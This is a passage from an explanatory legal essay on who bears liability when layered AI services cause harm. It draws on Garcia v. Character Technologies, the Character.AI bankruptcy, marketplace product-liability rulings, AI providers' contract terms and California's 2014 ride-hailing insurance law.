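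App stores may also have less legal protection when they process payments. In 2025, another federal judge in California let claims over casino-style apps proceed against Apple, Google and Meta because processing players' payments is different from publishing. On that reasoning, a store would have less protection for a paid companion chatbot than for the pharmacy's free one, though that difference has little to do with how dangerous either chatbot is.

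### The case for liability

The main argument for making hosts pay is that they control access. If a model provider discovers that its June update confuses weekly and daily doses, a cloud platform that hosts the model can withdraw the update from every customer in a day, while 500 businesses would take weeks to react. An app store can refuse a medical app until its maker names a responsible pharmacist.

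American negligence law already takes control into account. In Florida, for example, a company that creates a foreseeable risk to others owes them a duty of care only if it can control that risk. A model-access cloud that keeps serving a version after the provider has withdrawn it would easily fit that description. A compute cloud that does not know about the pharmacy's chatbot would not. A repository controls the risk only until somebody downloads the file.

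Supporters also point out that hosts can pay. That gives the patient a good reason to want a host in the case, but it doesn't show that the host did anything wrong, and the same argument would apply to the pharmacy's bank. The argument is more persuasive when the host has a stake in the product. Ramakrishnan notes that several leading AI developers have close partnerships with a small group of cloud companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. A cloud company that helps finance a model and then sells access to it has a much larger stake in the product than a telephone company has in the calls it carries.

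### Google in the Garcia case

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the main American test of how far up the chain such a claim can go. In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. He became deeply attached to one of the chatbots and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

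The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had been engineers at Google, where they worked on a conversational model called LaMDA. According to Garcia's complaint, Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left that November to start their own company. In May 2023 Google became the company's cloud supplier and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

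Google asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused in her *Order* (2025), signed on 20 May. At that early stage she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true.

The component claim relied on the rule that a parts supplier can be liable if it substantially participates in integrating its part into the product. Conway wrote that Garcia's claim would have failed if it had alleged only that the app used technology similar to what Google had already published. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's processors. Conway considered this enough to support the claim that Google had substantially participated. She contrasted Google's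 alleged role with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker and was not liable under this rule.

The reasoning about processors is the weakest part of the ruling. Garcia alleged that the chatbots were defective because they seemed too human, which has nothing to do with processors. Almost every AI product needs processors, so if supplying something essential were enough, every compute cloud would be a component maker. The claim makes more sense if it depends on the technology that Google allegedly contributed, but the ruling doesn't clearly separate that technology from the processors.

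Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, so she had to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Carelessness or routine business services would not be enough. Conway relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA as evidence of knowledge. She distinguished Google's help from that of Twitter, which the Supreme Court had refused to hold liable for an Islamic State attack because it offered its services to everybody on the same terms. Google allegedly tailored its cloud service to Character Technologies' needs.

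That distinction would protect most cloud providers, which sell the same service to everyone, but leave those that build something special for one customer open to liability. The finding on knowledge looks less secure. Eric Goldman, a law professor, explains in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider evidence of what either company had done since 2021 to correct the problem, and that this evidence might have changed the result later.

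Google's spokesperson said the company did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable for supplying the infrastructure.

Those positions never went to trial. Character Technologies settled several suits in early 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, and Google joined the settlement with Garcia. The companies did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money came from the app's maker and how much from its host.

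The settlement also left the larger legal questions open. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's words were speech with constitutional protection, which left Character Technologies free to argue the point again. She didn't discuss Section 230. She also didn't consider whether an app store could be liable, although Character.AI had more than 10 million downloads from Apple's and Google's stores and was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Apple was not a defendant. *Garcia* is therefore of some use in judging the liability of compute clouds with close ties to a customer, but of very little use for the other three kinds of host.

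### When the company closest to the victims runs out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, nine months after the settlements. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media, puts the company's spending on computing at $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company listed potential litigation costs among the causes, but it would probably have failed without any injury claims, and many small deployers could fail the same way.

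A new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models at an auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million to license some of the technology and buy certain legal claims that Character.ai holds. The court has yet to approve either sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

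The two sales would raise about $52 million, which may not be enough to pay everyone. In August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, it would use up more than $20 million between the filing and the planned closing date of 31 December, not counting lawyers' and bankers' fees. Secured lenders also collect before people with injury claims, who normally rank as ordinary creditors.

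The buyer is unlikely to be liable for past injuries. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when its bid was still $10 million. The contract required a court finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes. If the judge accepts similar terms, a child whom the app injured in September could claim against what remains of the old company but not against the new owner, which would run the same app. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings about how the court would treat the existing lawsuits. Dozens of state attorneys general have objected to the sale, but mainly over the privacy of children's chats.

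Bankruptcy ordinarily pauses suits against the bankrupt company but not against its suppliers. Suppose a family wins a $10 million judgment against the company, and ordinary creditors receive 20 cents on the dollar. The family gets $2 million from the company and can recover the other $8 million only if a host or model provider is also liable.

Later victims may have no such company to sue. To save money, Character Technologies stopped developing its own models, adapted open-weight models instead and moved to cheaper processors. The only upstream parties for someone injured in 2026 might therefore be a laboratory that published a free model and a cloud provider that rented out ordinary computing capacity, neither with the close ties that brought Google into *Garcia*.

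### Whether a host is a seller

Product law offers another way to hold a hosting platform liable. A shop that sells a defective kettle can be strictly liable along with the manufacturer. American courts have spent years deciding whether this rule applies to Amazon when another company sells through its website.

In *Oberdorf v. Amazon*, a dog leash bought through the site snapped back and blinded a woman in one eye, and neither she nor Amazon could find the seller. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law. The full court set that decision aside to reconsider it, but the parties settled before a final ruling. In 2020 a California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable in *Bolger v. Amazon* for a laptop battery that exploded. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it, and the court thought this role mattered more than whether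 Amazon had ever owned the battery. A year later another California panel extended the rule to a hoverboard that the outside seller had shipped itself.

The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in 2021. In *Amazon v. McMillan*, a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that an overseas company sold through Amazon's site. The court held that Amazon was not a seller because it never held title to the remote, even though it had stored and delivered it.

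The California approach would suit an app store fairly well, since the store reviews the app, sets the terms and often collects the money. In *Garcia*, Conway relied on a Florida decision that had treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit over a crash, and if an app is a product, the store that sells it looks rather like a retailer. Under the Texas approach, the store would probably escape liability, because the app's maker normally keeps ownership and only licenses the app. Texas and many other states also protect retailers that merely pass on a product, with exceptions such as when the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, which would matter for a company like Character Technologies.

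Section 230 has been a weak defence in these cases. The California court in *Bolger* rejected it because the claims were about selling a dangerous object, not publishing the listing. A federal appeal court rejected it for the same reason, although it ruled for Amazon on the question of title under Maryland law.

The EU's Product Liability Directive makes an online platform on which consumers buy from traders liable for a defective product only if two conditions hold. First, the platform must have presented the product, or otherwise enabled the sale, in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the platform or somebody under its control was supplying it. Second, the victim must be unable to identify a responsible company in the EU, and the platform must fail to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

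An app store can often avoid liability by showing the maker's name clearly and answering the victim's letter. It is more likely to be liable when the maker has no presence in Europe, because there may be nobody suitable to name. The rule would at least cover a death like the one in *Garcia*.

| Rule | Compute cloud | Model-access cloud | Repository | App store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component reasoning in *Garcia* | Possible if it tailors its service to the customer | More likely, since it supplies the running model | Unlikely | Unlikely |
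| California's marketplace rulings | Unlikely | Possible if access to a model counts as a product | Unlikely for free downloads | Likely |
| Texas's ownership test | No | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| EU platform rule | No | No, because it sells to businesses | Rarely | Yes, if both conditions hold |

The marketplace rules mostly don't cover the model-access cloud, the only host that handles the wrong answer as it is generated, because courts and lawmakers designed those rules for shops. The directive may still cover the cloud's operator as a component maker. It defines components to include digital services that are connected to a product and that the product needs to perform one of its functions, and the pharmacy's chatbot cannot answer anything unless the cloud runs the model. As a component maker, the operator would be liable if its own service was defective, for instance because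 it kept running a model version that the provider had withdrawn. If the service worked properly and the flaw was in the model, the operator would argue that someone else made the defective component.

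## The case for leaving the division to contracts

The pharmacy, the model provider and the hosting platform already have contracts with one another, and a contract can move a loss from the company a court holds liable to another. Some people conclude that lawmakers need not worry much about which company is liable first, because the companies will redistribute the loss themselves.

The argument comes from *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), by the economist Ronald Coase. In his best-known example, a rancher's cattle trample a neighbour's crops. If the two can bargain for free, Coase argued, they will settle on the same number of cattle and the same crops whether or not the law makes the rancher pay for the damage.

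Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has a 1-in-20 chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 injury, an expected cost of $50,000 a year. The pharmacy could remove the risk with a $5,000 database check, or the provider could remove it with $30,000 of extra training. If the law makes the pharmacy pay for injuries, the pharmacy buys the check. If the law makes the provider pay, the provider can take $10,000 off the pharmacy's fees in return for installing the check. Both are then better off than if the provider had spent $30,000 on training. The pharmacy installs the check under either rule, so the rule affects only who pays for it. Even that effect tends to disappear, because a provider that has to cover injuries will charge more for the model.

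The argument applies better to layered services than to ranching, because ranchers don't choose their neighbours, while the provider and the pharmacy already agree on a price and could easily add a clause about injuries. They can also fit the terms to the product better than a statute can, with different terms for a dosage chatbot and a travel chatbot.

It needs several conditions, though:

- Bargaining costs less than the loss it would prevent.
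- Both sides know roughly how likely the harm is and what each could do about it.
- The starting rule is clear, so both know what they are trading.
- Each company can pay what it promises.
- Everybody who might bear the loss is a party to the deal.

Coase knew that the first condition often fails, and he thought the choice of legal rule mattered a great deal when it did.

### What the standard terms provide

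Model providers usually cap what either side can recover from the other. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limits each party's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and rules out lost profits and other consequential damages. These terms have been in force since 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms* on ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. The limits apply to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, and the parties agree that they form "an essential basis of the bargain". This is close to Coase's point, since the parties agree on a price with the cap in mind.

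OpenAI's agreement with business customers, effective from 1 January 2026, also limits recovery to 12 months' payments, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. ConductAtlas quotes the same limit from Cohere, a third model provider, and from Synthesia, which sells finished AI video software. When a pharmacy buys a finished chatbot, a cap may therefore apply to each contract. If the pharmacy pays the chatbot's maker $20,000 a year, and the maker pays the model provider $5,000 of that, the pharmacy can recover at most $20,000 from the maker, and the maker at most $5,000 from the provider.

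OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities or the customer's unpaid bills, according to ConductAtlas. Anthropic lifts its cap only for indemnities. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms for American customers, would probably still stop a provider from using a cap to escape liability for deliberate harm. A provider that merely failed to test dosing schedules would keep the cap's protection.

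Providers also disclaim accuracy. Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and leaves the customer to judge whether the answers suit its purpose and when a person should review them. The customer must also warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. A pharmacy can put that warning under the chat window, but a dosage chatbot is of little use if its users must check every dose elsewhere. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, states that OpenAI's services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Advice on how often to take a prescribed tablet probably counts as treatment.

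Providers do accept one large risk, copyright. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers and pay the judgment if somebody claims that the service, its training data or its outputs infringe intellectual property. OpenAI makes a similar promise to business customers. Microsoft, Google, IBM and Adobe had done the same by the end of 2023, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Anthropic's and OpenAI's liability caps do not apply to these promises.

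Providers' promises to cover their customers' losses from copyright claims are the best real-world evidence for Coase's argument. Only the provider knows what is in the training data, so it can avoid a copyright claim more cheaply than its customers can. Providers took on the loss within about a year of the technology becoming popular, though no statute forced them to.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises both exclude claims that arise because the customer altered the output, combined it with somebody else's technology, supplied the offending material, or should have known that the use was infringing. OpenAI also excludes customers who switched off or ignored its filters, and anyone using a test version. If the pharmacy's chatbot mixes the model's output with the pharmacy's own drug database, a provider could argue that the exclusion for combined technology applies, even against an infringement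 claim.

Anthropic makes no matching promise about injuries. Under the indemnity in its terms that could apply, the customer must defend Anthropic, and pay any judgment, in a third party's suit "related to" the inputs of the customer or its users, other data from the customer, or a use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. The patient's question is an input, and so is the database entry containing "qw". Read literally, the clause makes the pharmacy cover a patient's suit against Anthropic. The customer is excused to the extent that the suit arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the agreement or violation of law, but ordinary negligence is not on that list. American courts are often reluctant to make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract is explicit, so the pharmacy would have a decent argument against paying for Anthropic's.

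Hosting platforms take much the same approach. OpenAI is also a host, because people can build and share customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. It makes the builder solely responsible for output based on the builder's configuration. Users connect other companies' apps at their own risk, and OpenAI may review or remove those apps but accepts no duty to do so. Amazon's terms for Bedrock also leave customers responsible for what the model produces. If the pharmacy uses a model through a cloud platform, it may still be bound by the provider's terms. In March 2024, businesses that used Anthropic's models through Google's cloud had to sign a separate agreement with Anthropic (Anthropic, 2024).

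### The $1,000,000 loss under a $60,000 cap

Suppose the pharmacy rents its model directly from a provider that also hosts it, and has paid $60,000 in fees over the past year under terms like Anthropic's. A court puts 60 percent of the fault for the wrong dose on the provider and 40 percent on the pharmacy. Both companies can pay, and the patient can collect the full $1,000,000 in damages from either.

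| Patient collects from | Effect of the contract | Pharmacy bears | Provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either company | None, so the companies divide the loss by fault | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Pharmacy | The cap limits the pharmacy's claim against the provider | $940,000 | $60,000 |
| Pharmacy | The arbitrator treats the whole payment as a consequential loss | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Provider | The cap limits the provider's claim against the pharmacy | $60,000 | $940,000 |
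| Provider | The pharmacy's indemnity applies, and the cap does not limit it | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In the fourth row, the cap protects the pharmacy as well as the provider. It limits "each party", so without the indemnity the provider could recover only $60,000 from a pharmacy that was 40 percent at fault. The wording of the indemnity is therefore worth up to $940,000 to the provider. These figures assume that the cap covers a claim for contribution, which is likely but not certain. The cap applies to any damages "arising out of or related to" the terms, and an arbitrator in San Francisco would decide the question for Anthropic's American customers.

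The $60,000 and the $940,000 depend on whom the patient's lawyer chose to sue and whether the indemnity covers the suit, not on who could have prevented the error. The kind of bargain Coase had in mind would have started from the cost of the database check.

The cap would also limit what the pharmacy's liability insurer could recover from the provider after paying the patient. The indemnity does not fully protect the provider either. If the pharmacy has $200,000 and no insurance that covers AI, the provider in the last row still loses $800,000.

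### Where the bargain breaks down

The patient signed none of these contracts, so a cap agreed between the pharmacy and the provider does not stop the patient from suing the provider for the full amount. The Coasean view therefore covers only how the companies divide the loss among themselves, and needs another rule for what they owe the patient. Its more careful supporters accept this, and would combine free bargaining between companies with joint liability to the victim. The EU has gone some way in that direction. Its directive stops companies from using contract terms against the patient but lets them agree not to seek repayment from a small software maker.

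Contracts can still hurt patients indirectly by giving the provider less reason to fix a flaw, and the next patient is not a party to the contract either.

The second difficulty is that small customers don't bargain. Anthropic's terms bind a business as soon as it uses the service, and Anthropic can change them on 30 days' notice. They also provide that neither side counts as the drafter, which looks like an attempt to avoid the usual rule that courts read unclear wording against whoever wrote it. The terms allow amendments that both sides sign, and a hospital group spending millions can probably get one. But for a corner pharmacy paying $2,000 a year, ten hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour would cost twice as much as the service.

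Standard terms can be fair even when nobody negotiated them. Most people never read the warranty on a washing machine, but competition keeps warranties reasonable. The copyright promises show that this can happen with AI too, but copyright suits against AI companies were in the news, and businesses could easily compare providers' promises. Competition is less likely to work this way for errors such as confusing "weekly" with "daily", because almost no pharmacy can compare how often rival models make them.

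Ignorance of the risk also distorts the price. In the example, the cap shifts $540,000 from the provider to the pharmacy if the patient sues the pharmacy. If the true risk is 1 in 20 a year, accepting the cap costs the pharmacy an average of $27,000 a year. If the pharmacy believes the risk is 1 in 1,000, it will put that cost at $540 and accept the cap for a $1,000 discount. The provider may know that the risk is higher, but it has no particular reason to correct the mistake.

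Even well-informed deployers would struggle to act together. Suppose retraining the model would cost $1,000,000 and protect 500 pharmacies. Each would be willing to pay its $2,000 share, but each does better if the other 499 pay, so very few would approach the provider.

### Bank customers and their AI agents

Consumer contracts are very unlike the bargain Coase described. In autumn 2026 several large American banks told customers that they would bear the losses if their AI agents made mistakes. Inteligencia (2026) reported in *AI Agent Liability* that Citi, PNC and Citizens had joined JPMorgan and Bank of America, that the banks would not reverse transactions started by agents, and that Citi's terms apply even if hackers have taken over the agent. Hindustan Times was still reporting the warnings on 29 November, in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

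JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) supports the main point of these reports, but the bank last updated it on 18 March, earlier than they suggest. A customer who lets an AI agent log in authorises whatever it does, and the bank may treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own. The customer is responsible for the agent's errors, even when it misunderstands the customer's instructions or exceeds its authority, and must indemnify the bank if a third party sues over them. The limits on the bank's own liability are subject to any legal duty it has to act in good faith and with reasonable care.

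The word "authorise" matters because of Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic payments. According to *AI in banking*, from the banking software company Backbase, the rule limits a customer's loss from unauthorised transfers to $50 if the customer reports them within two days, but does not limit losses from authorised ones. The statute behind the rule voids contract terms that waive a customer's rights under it, so JPMorgan cannot simply contract out of Regulation E. A court may have to decide whether a customer who told an agent to pay the gas bill also authorised it to send $8,000 to a stranger.

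The contract with the agent's maker may not help the customer. Under OpenAI's terms for its agents, the customer is responsible for transactions the agents make and should promptly raise any errors with the bank. Under the bank's terms, the same transaction counts as the customer's own. Both contracts are standard, and each is understandable on its own, but together they leave the whole $8,000 with the customer, the only party who couldn't negotiate either of them.

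The banks' defence is reasonable, because they can't see how an outside agent works and the customer chose it. JPMorgan also blocks agents that log in with customers' credentials and supports sharing data through approved intermediaries instead, according to a spokesperson quoted in Hong's 'You don't want rogue agents' (2026). Citi exempts its own agents from the added liability, according to Inteligencia. This fits Coase's prediction that a loss will move to the company that controls the risk. The exemption also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agent over a rival's, even if the rival's is better.

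### Bills that would override the contracts

Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act, the US Senate bill that puts the developer first in line for liability, would ban some of these terms. A developer could not use its contract with a deployer to waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm that its product causes. A similar ban would cover the terms and conditions that developers and deployers give to everyone else. Clauses that broke either rule would be unenforceable.

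The bill does not define "unreasonably". A $60,000 cap on a $1,000,000 injury looks unreasonable, but a provider could reply that the pharmacy got a low price in return, and judges could disagree for years. More seriously, section 201 does not mention indemnities. A provider that lost its cap could ask the pharmacy for a broader promise to cover patients' claims, and end up in the position shown in the last row of the table. The bank's customers would get only partial help, because the ban might cover the agent maker's terms but probably not those of a bank that neither develops nor operates the agent.

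The Future of Life Institute's model bill for state legislatures closes that gap. It bans indemnities for the developer and voids any contract term that limits claims under the bill, which would include the pharmacy's claim for contribution. If the model was defective, the loss would again be split into $400,000 and $600,000, as in the first row. The ban covers only indemnities that protect the developer, so a cloud platform could still demand one from the pharmacy.

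The ban also applies to agreements the companies make after the harm, which seems a mistake. By then they know who was hurt, how badly and roughly why, so they can bargain far better than when they signed their contract. A provider that settles with the pharmacy will usually want the pharmacy to promise to handle any remaining claims, and the bill would void that promise.

The usual objection to such bans is that providers will raise their prices and deployers will be no better off. Suppose 1,000 pharmacies each pay a provider $60,000 a year, and one in 200 faces a $1,000,000 claim each year, for a total of five claims, with fault divided 60/40 as before. If the patients sue the pharmacies, lifting the cap costs the provider $540,000 more per claim, or $2.7 million a year. If the provider passes this on in full, each pharmacy's annual bill rises by $2,700, or 4.5 percent, and its expected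 annual loss falls by the same amount.

Nobody gains on average, but a corner pharmacy has swapped a 1-in-200 chance of an extra $540,000 bill, which might close it, for a fee it can plan for. That is useful to a small firm but worth very little to a national chain, which could absorb the loss and might have preferred the lower price.

The calculation changes if the provider can reduce errors. Suppose it could halve injuries by spending $500,000 a year on better training. Under the cap, this would save the provider only $150,000 a year, so it won't do it. Without the cap, it would save $1.5 million, so it pays for the training. Prices then rise by $1,700 per pharmacy instead of $2,700, while each pharmacy's expected loss falls from $4,700 to $1,000. Deployers of every size are better off, and two or three fewer patients a year are hospitalized.

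Overriding the contracts therefore helps small deployers most when the provider could cheaply prevent the harm but doesn't try because of the cap. When only the pharmacy's own check would prevent the harm, the ban in effect makes the pharmacy buy insurance from the provider at the provider's price, and a provider that can't tell pharmacies from travel agents will charge both for it. Some providers might forbid medical uses instead, which would leave small pharmacies with fewer models to choose from.

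## Whether gaps open between layers: ride-hailing insurance from 2013 to 2015

Each insurer writes its own exclusions, so a loss can end up outside every company's policy. People who trust private bargaining expect someone to notice such a gap and sell cover for it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict this for AI in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that ordinary liability policies already cover many AI losses without mentioning them, and that policies expressly covering AI will grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

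Supporters of statutory rules expect each company to rely on another's insurance for as long as it can, so that an injured person is the first to discover a gap in coverage. In under two years of ride-hailing in California, companies left such a gap, one of them partly filled it, and the legislature then closed most of the rest.

### The 2013 rule and the New Year's Eve crash

In September 2013 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the state's passenger carriers, wrote the first state rules for companies like Uber and Lyft. It called them transportation network companies, or TNCs, and required each to carry at least $1,000,000 of liability insurance per accident while its drivers were "providing TNC services". *Closing the App Gap with Insurance Requirements for Transportation Network Companies* (Kelly, 2014) notes that the commission never defined that phrase. Drivers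 spend much of an evening with the app on, waiting for a request, and the rule did not settle whether that time counted.

At about eight in the evening on 31 December 2013, Syed Muzaffar turned right at a red light in San Francisco and hit six-year-old Sofia Liu, her mother and her younger brother in a crosswalk. Sofia died in hospital, and her mother and brother survived with serious injuries. Muzaffar told the police that he had been looking for a passenger on UberX, the Uber service in which people drive their own cars. The next day Uber said that he "was not providing services on the Uber system" at the time.

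Uber maintained that a driver with no passenger was not working for it, so its $1,000,000 policy did not apply. Muzaffar's personal car insurance would pay at most $30,000. Dolan (2017), the family's lawyer, wrote in *Looking Back On The Impact Of The First Uber Wrongful Death Lawsuit* that the medical bills alone came to more than $500,000 and that Muzaffar had no other assets. Dolan was not neutral, but Kelly cites press reports with a similar figure.

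The family sued Uber and the driver, Muzaffar, in January 2014. Uber settled in July 2015, so no judge ruled on whether it was liable for a driver who was waiting for work. The court filings did not disclose the terms, according to CBS News. A jury convicted Muzaffar of misdemeanour manslaughter in 2018 (Shoot, 2018, *Ex-Uber Driver Convicted of Vehicular Manslaughter in San Francisco Lawsuit*).

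### Why neither insurer clearly owed the money

Personal car policies usually contain a livery exclusion, a clause that removes cover while the owner drives for hire. In March 2014 the California Department of Insurance's *Insurance and Transportation Network Companies* compared the clauses of six large insurers. One clause excluded accidents while the car was "available for hire by the public", which could end the cover as soon as the driver opened the app. Others applied only while the car carried people for a charge, which arguably left a waiting driver covered. California had nearly 100 car insurers, so an injured pedestrian's compensation could depend on which one the driver had chosen.

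The regulator saw a small chance that both insurers would refuse to pay, leaving the victim with only the driver's savings. The ride-hailing companies answered that personal insurers very rarely refused, and they may have been right. The regulator pointed out that an insurer with a $30,000 limit might pay the full amount because fighting over the exclusion in court would cost more. But a payment of that size would not help victims much.

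That is close to what happened to the Liu family. Uber's representative told legislators that the case involved no gap because the driver's own insurer had paid. By that account, the family's main problem was that the policy covered about 6 percent of their medical bills. A rule naming the insurer who must pay would have done little for them without a higher limit.

Private bargaining was bound to be difficult because Uber and the driver's insurer each had a contract with the driver but not with each other. To agree on who covered the waiting time, Uber would have needed separate deals with dozens of insurers, many of which probably did not know which of their customers drove for money.

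Uber nevertheless bought insurance for waiting drivers in mid-March 2014, about ten weeks after the crash and before any law required it. The policy covered up to $50,000 per injured person, $100,000 per accident and $25,000 for property damage. According to Engadget's *Uber now insures drivers (and passengers)* (2014), it applied only if the driver's personal policy would not pay. Uber appeared to be the first company to offer such cover, according to Carrier Management (2014). The San Francisco Bay Guardian quoted Uber's promise to cover any potential "insurance gap" but noted that the new cover did not help the Liu family.

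Uber moved quickly and paid for the cover itself, which is the best evidence in the episode for private bargaining. The evidence is hard to interpret because Uber acted while a lawsuit was pending, a regulator was holding hearings and a bill was already before the legislature. Nothing obliged Uber to keep the cover or its rivals to match it. The $100,000 limit would have paid about a fifth of the Liu family's medical bills.

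### The fight over AB 2293

Susan Bonilla, a member of the California Assembly, introduced Assembly Bill 2293 in February 2014. Two insurers' associations sponsored it, according to a Senate floor analysis by the California Legislature (2014). They wanted to stop personal car policies from paying for commercial driving. The trial lawyers, who often sue insurers, supported the bill because it would give injured people somebody to collect from. Dolan told senators that cooperation between the two groups was a sign of a problem.

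The ride-hailing companies opposed early versions of the bill. According to the California Senate Insurance Committee's *AB 2293 (Bonilla)* (2014), Uber argued that there was "no worrisome gap" and that its coverage of $50,000 per person was already more than three times the state minimum of $15,000. But California had set that minimum in 1974, and the committee's staff calculated that it would have been about $72,000 in 2014 dollars, more than Uber's coverage.

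Lyft objected that a driver with the app on might be running errands or having a cup of coffee. It also warned that generous cover would tempt drivers to stay logged on or buy less insurance of their own. Taxi drivers thought the bill was too weak and wanted commercial cover at all times. They pointed to drivers who turned the app off to serve regular customers privately, or while hurrying to an area where fares had risen. The staff accepted that the app gave the law a bright line, though "not necessarily an accurate one".

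The remaining dispute was over price. The companies expected a high coverage requirement for waiting drivers to raise their insurance costs by 30 to 40 percent. Insurers could not show whether that increase was reasonable, because there was almost no data on crashes by waiting drivers. The Public Utilities Commission had proposed $1,000,000 of cover from the moment a driver logged on. Bonilla's bill at one stage required $500,000 of excess cover, which the last amendments in August cut to $200,000.

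The smaller figure made the deal possible. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 0 and the Senate by 30 to 4, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 17 September 2014. The insurers described the law as a middle ground that Uber and Lyft could support, in a news release carried by InsuranceNewsNet (*California Governor Signs Bill Fixing TNC's Insurance Gaps*, 2014). Three rival bills, which would have treated the companies more like taxi firms, died in committee.

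### How the statute assigns a claim

Regulators divide a ride-hailing driver's working time into three Periods:

- Period 1: the app is on and the driver is waiting for a request.
- Period 2: the driver has accepted a request and is on the way to the passenger.
- Period 3: the passenger is in the car.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2293* (2014) requires $1,000,000 of primary cover in both Period 2 and Period 3. For Period 1 it requires primary cover of $50,000 per injured person, $100,000 per accident and $30,000 for property, which either the company or the driver may buy. The company must add at least $200,000 of excess cover that protects both of them.

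Suppose a driver who is waiting for a request hits a cyclist. The statute then works like this:

1. The ride-hailing company must cooperate with the other insurers and give them the exact times at which the driver logged on and off.
2. If the driver was logged on, the driver's personal policy pays nothing, unless it expressly covers ride-hailing.
3. The ride-hailing insurer pays first. It cannot wait for the personal insurer to refuse the claim.
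4. The same insurer has the only duty to defend, meaning that it must hire and pay the lawyers if the cyclist sues.
5. If the claim exceeds the primary limit, the excess policy pays up to its own limit.
6. If the driver bought the primary policy and let it lapse, the company's insurance pays from the first dollar.

The duty to defend matters because it begins before anybody knows who was at fault. Without the fourth rule, two insurers could each refuse to hire a lawyer by saying the other should, and the driver would face the lawsuit alone. The insurers could still argue about the bill afterwards, but by then the driver might have lost the case.

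Under the statute, Uber can still be sued for more than the required insurance, but the statute does not decide whether the company is responsible for its drivers' mistakes. California therefore gave the cyclist an insurer to collect from without settling the argument that Uber and the Liu family had in court. Legislators could do something similar for a layered AI service by naming who pays the methotrexate patient first, while the pharmacy and the model provider continue to dispute fault.

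The rules took effect on 1 July 2015. California has amended them since, most recently to reduce coverage for crashes caused by uninsured motorists, but personal insurers keep their release under section 5434 of the California Public Utilities Code.

### A $180,000 injury in Period 1

Suppose the cyclist's injuries cost $180,000. The Uber driver has no savings and only the minimum personal policy, which pays $15,000 per injured person. The table assumes that Uber's voluntary cover paid only when the personal insurer paid nothing, as the committee's staff described it.

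| When the crash happens | Personal insurer pays | Ride-hailing insurers pay | Cyclist is short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014, personal insurer accepts the claim | $15,000 | $0 | $165,000 |
| January 2014, personal insurer refuses | $0 | $0 | $180,000 |
| April 2014, personal insurer accepts the claim | $15,000 | $0 | $165,000 |
| April 2014, personal insurer refuses | $0 | $50,000 | $130,000 |
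| After 1 July 2015 | $0 | $180,000 | $0 |

Under the voluntary cover, the cyclist was $35,000 better off if the driver's insurer refused to pay. After July 2015, the primary policy pays $50,000 and the excess policy pays the other $130,000. The cyclist is fully compensated only because of the $200,000 in excess cover, which the companies resisted most.

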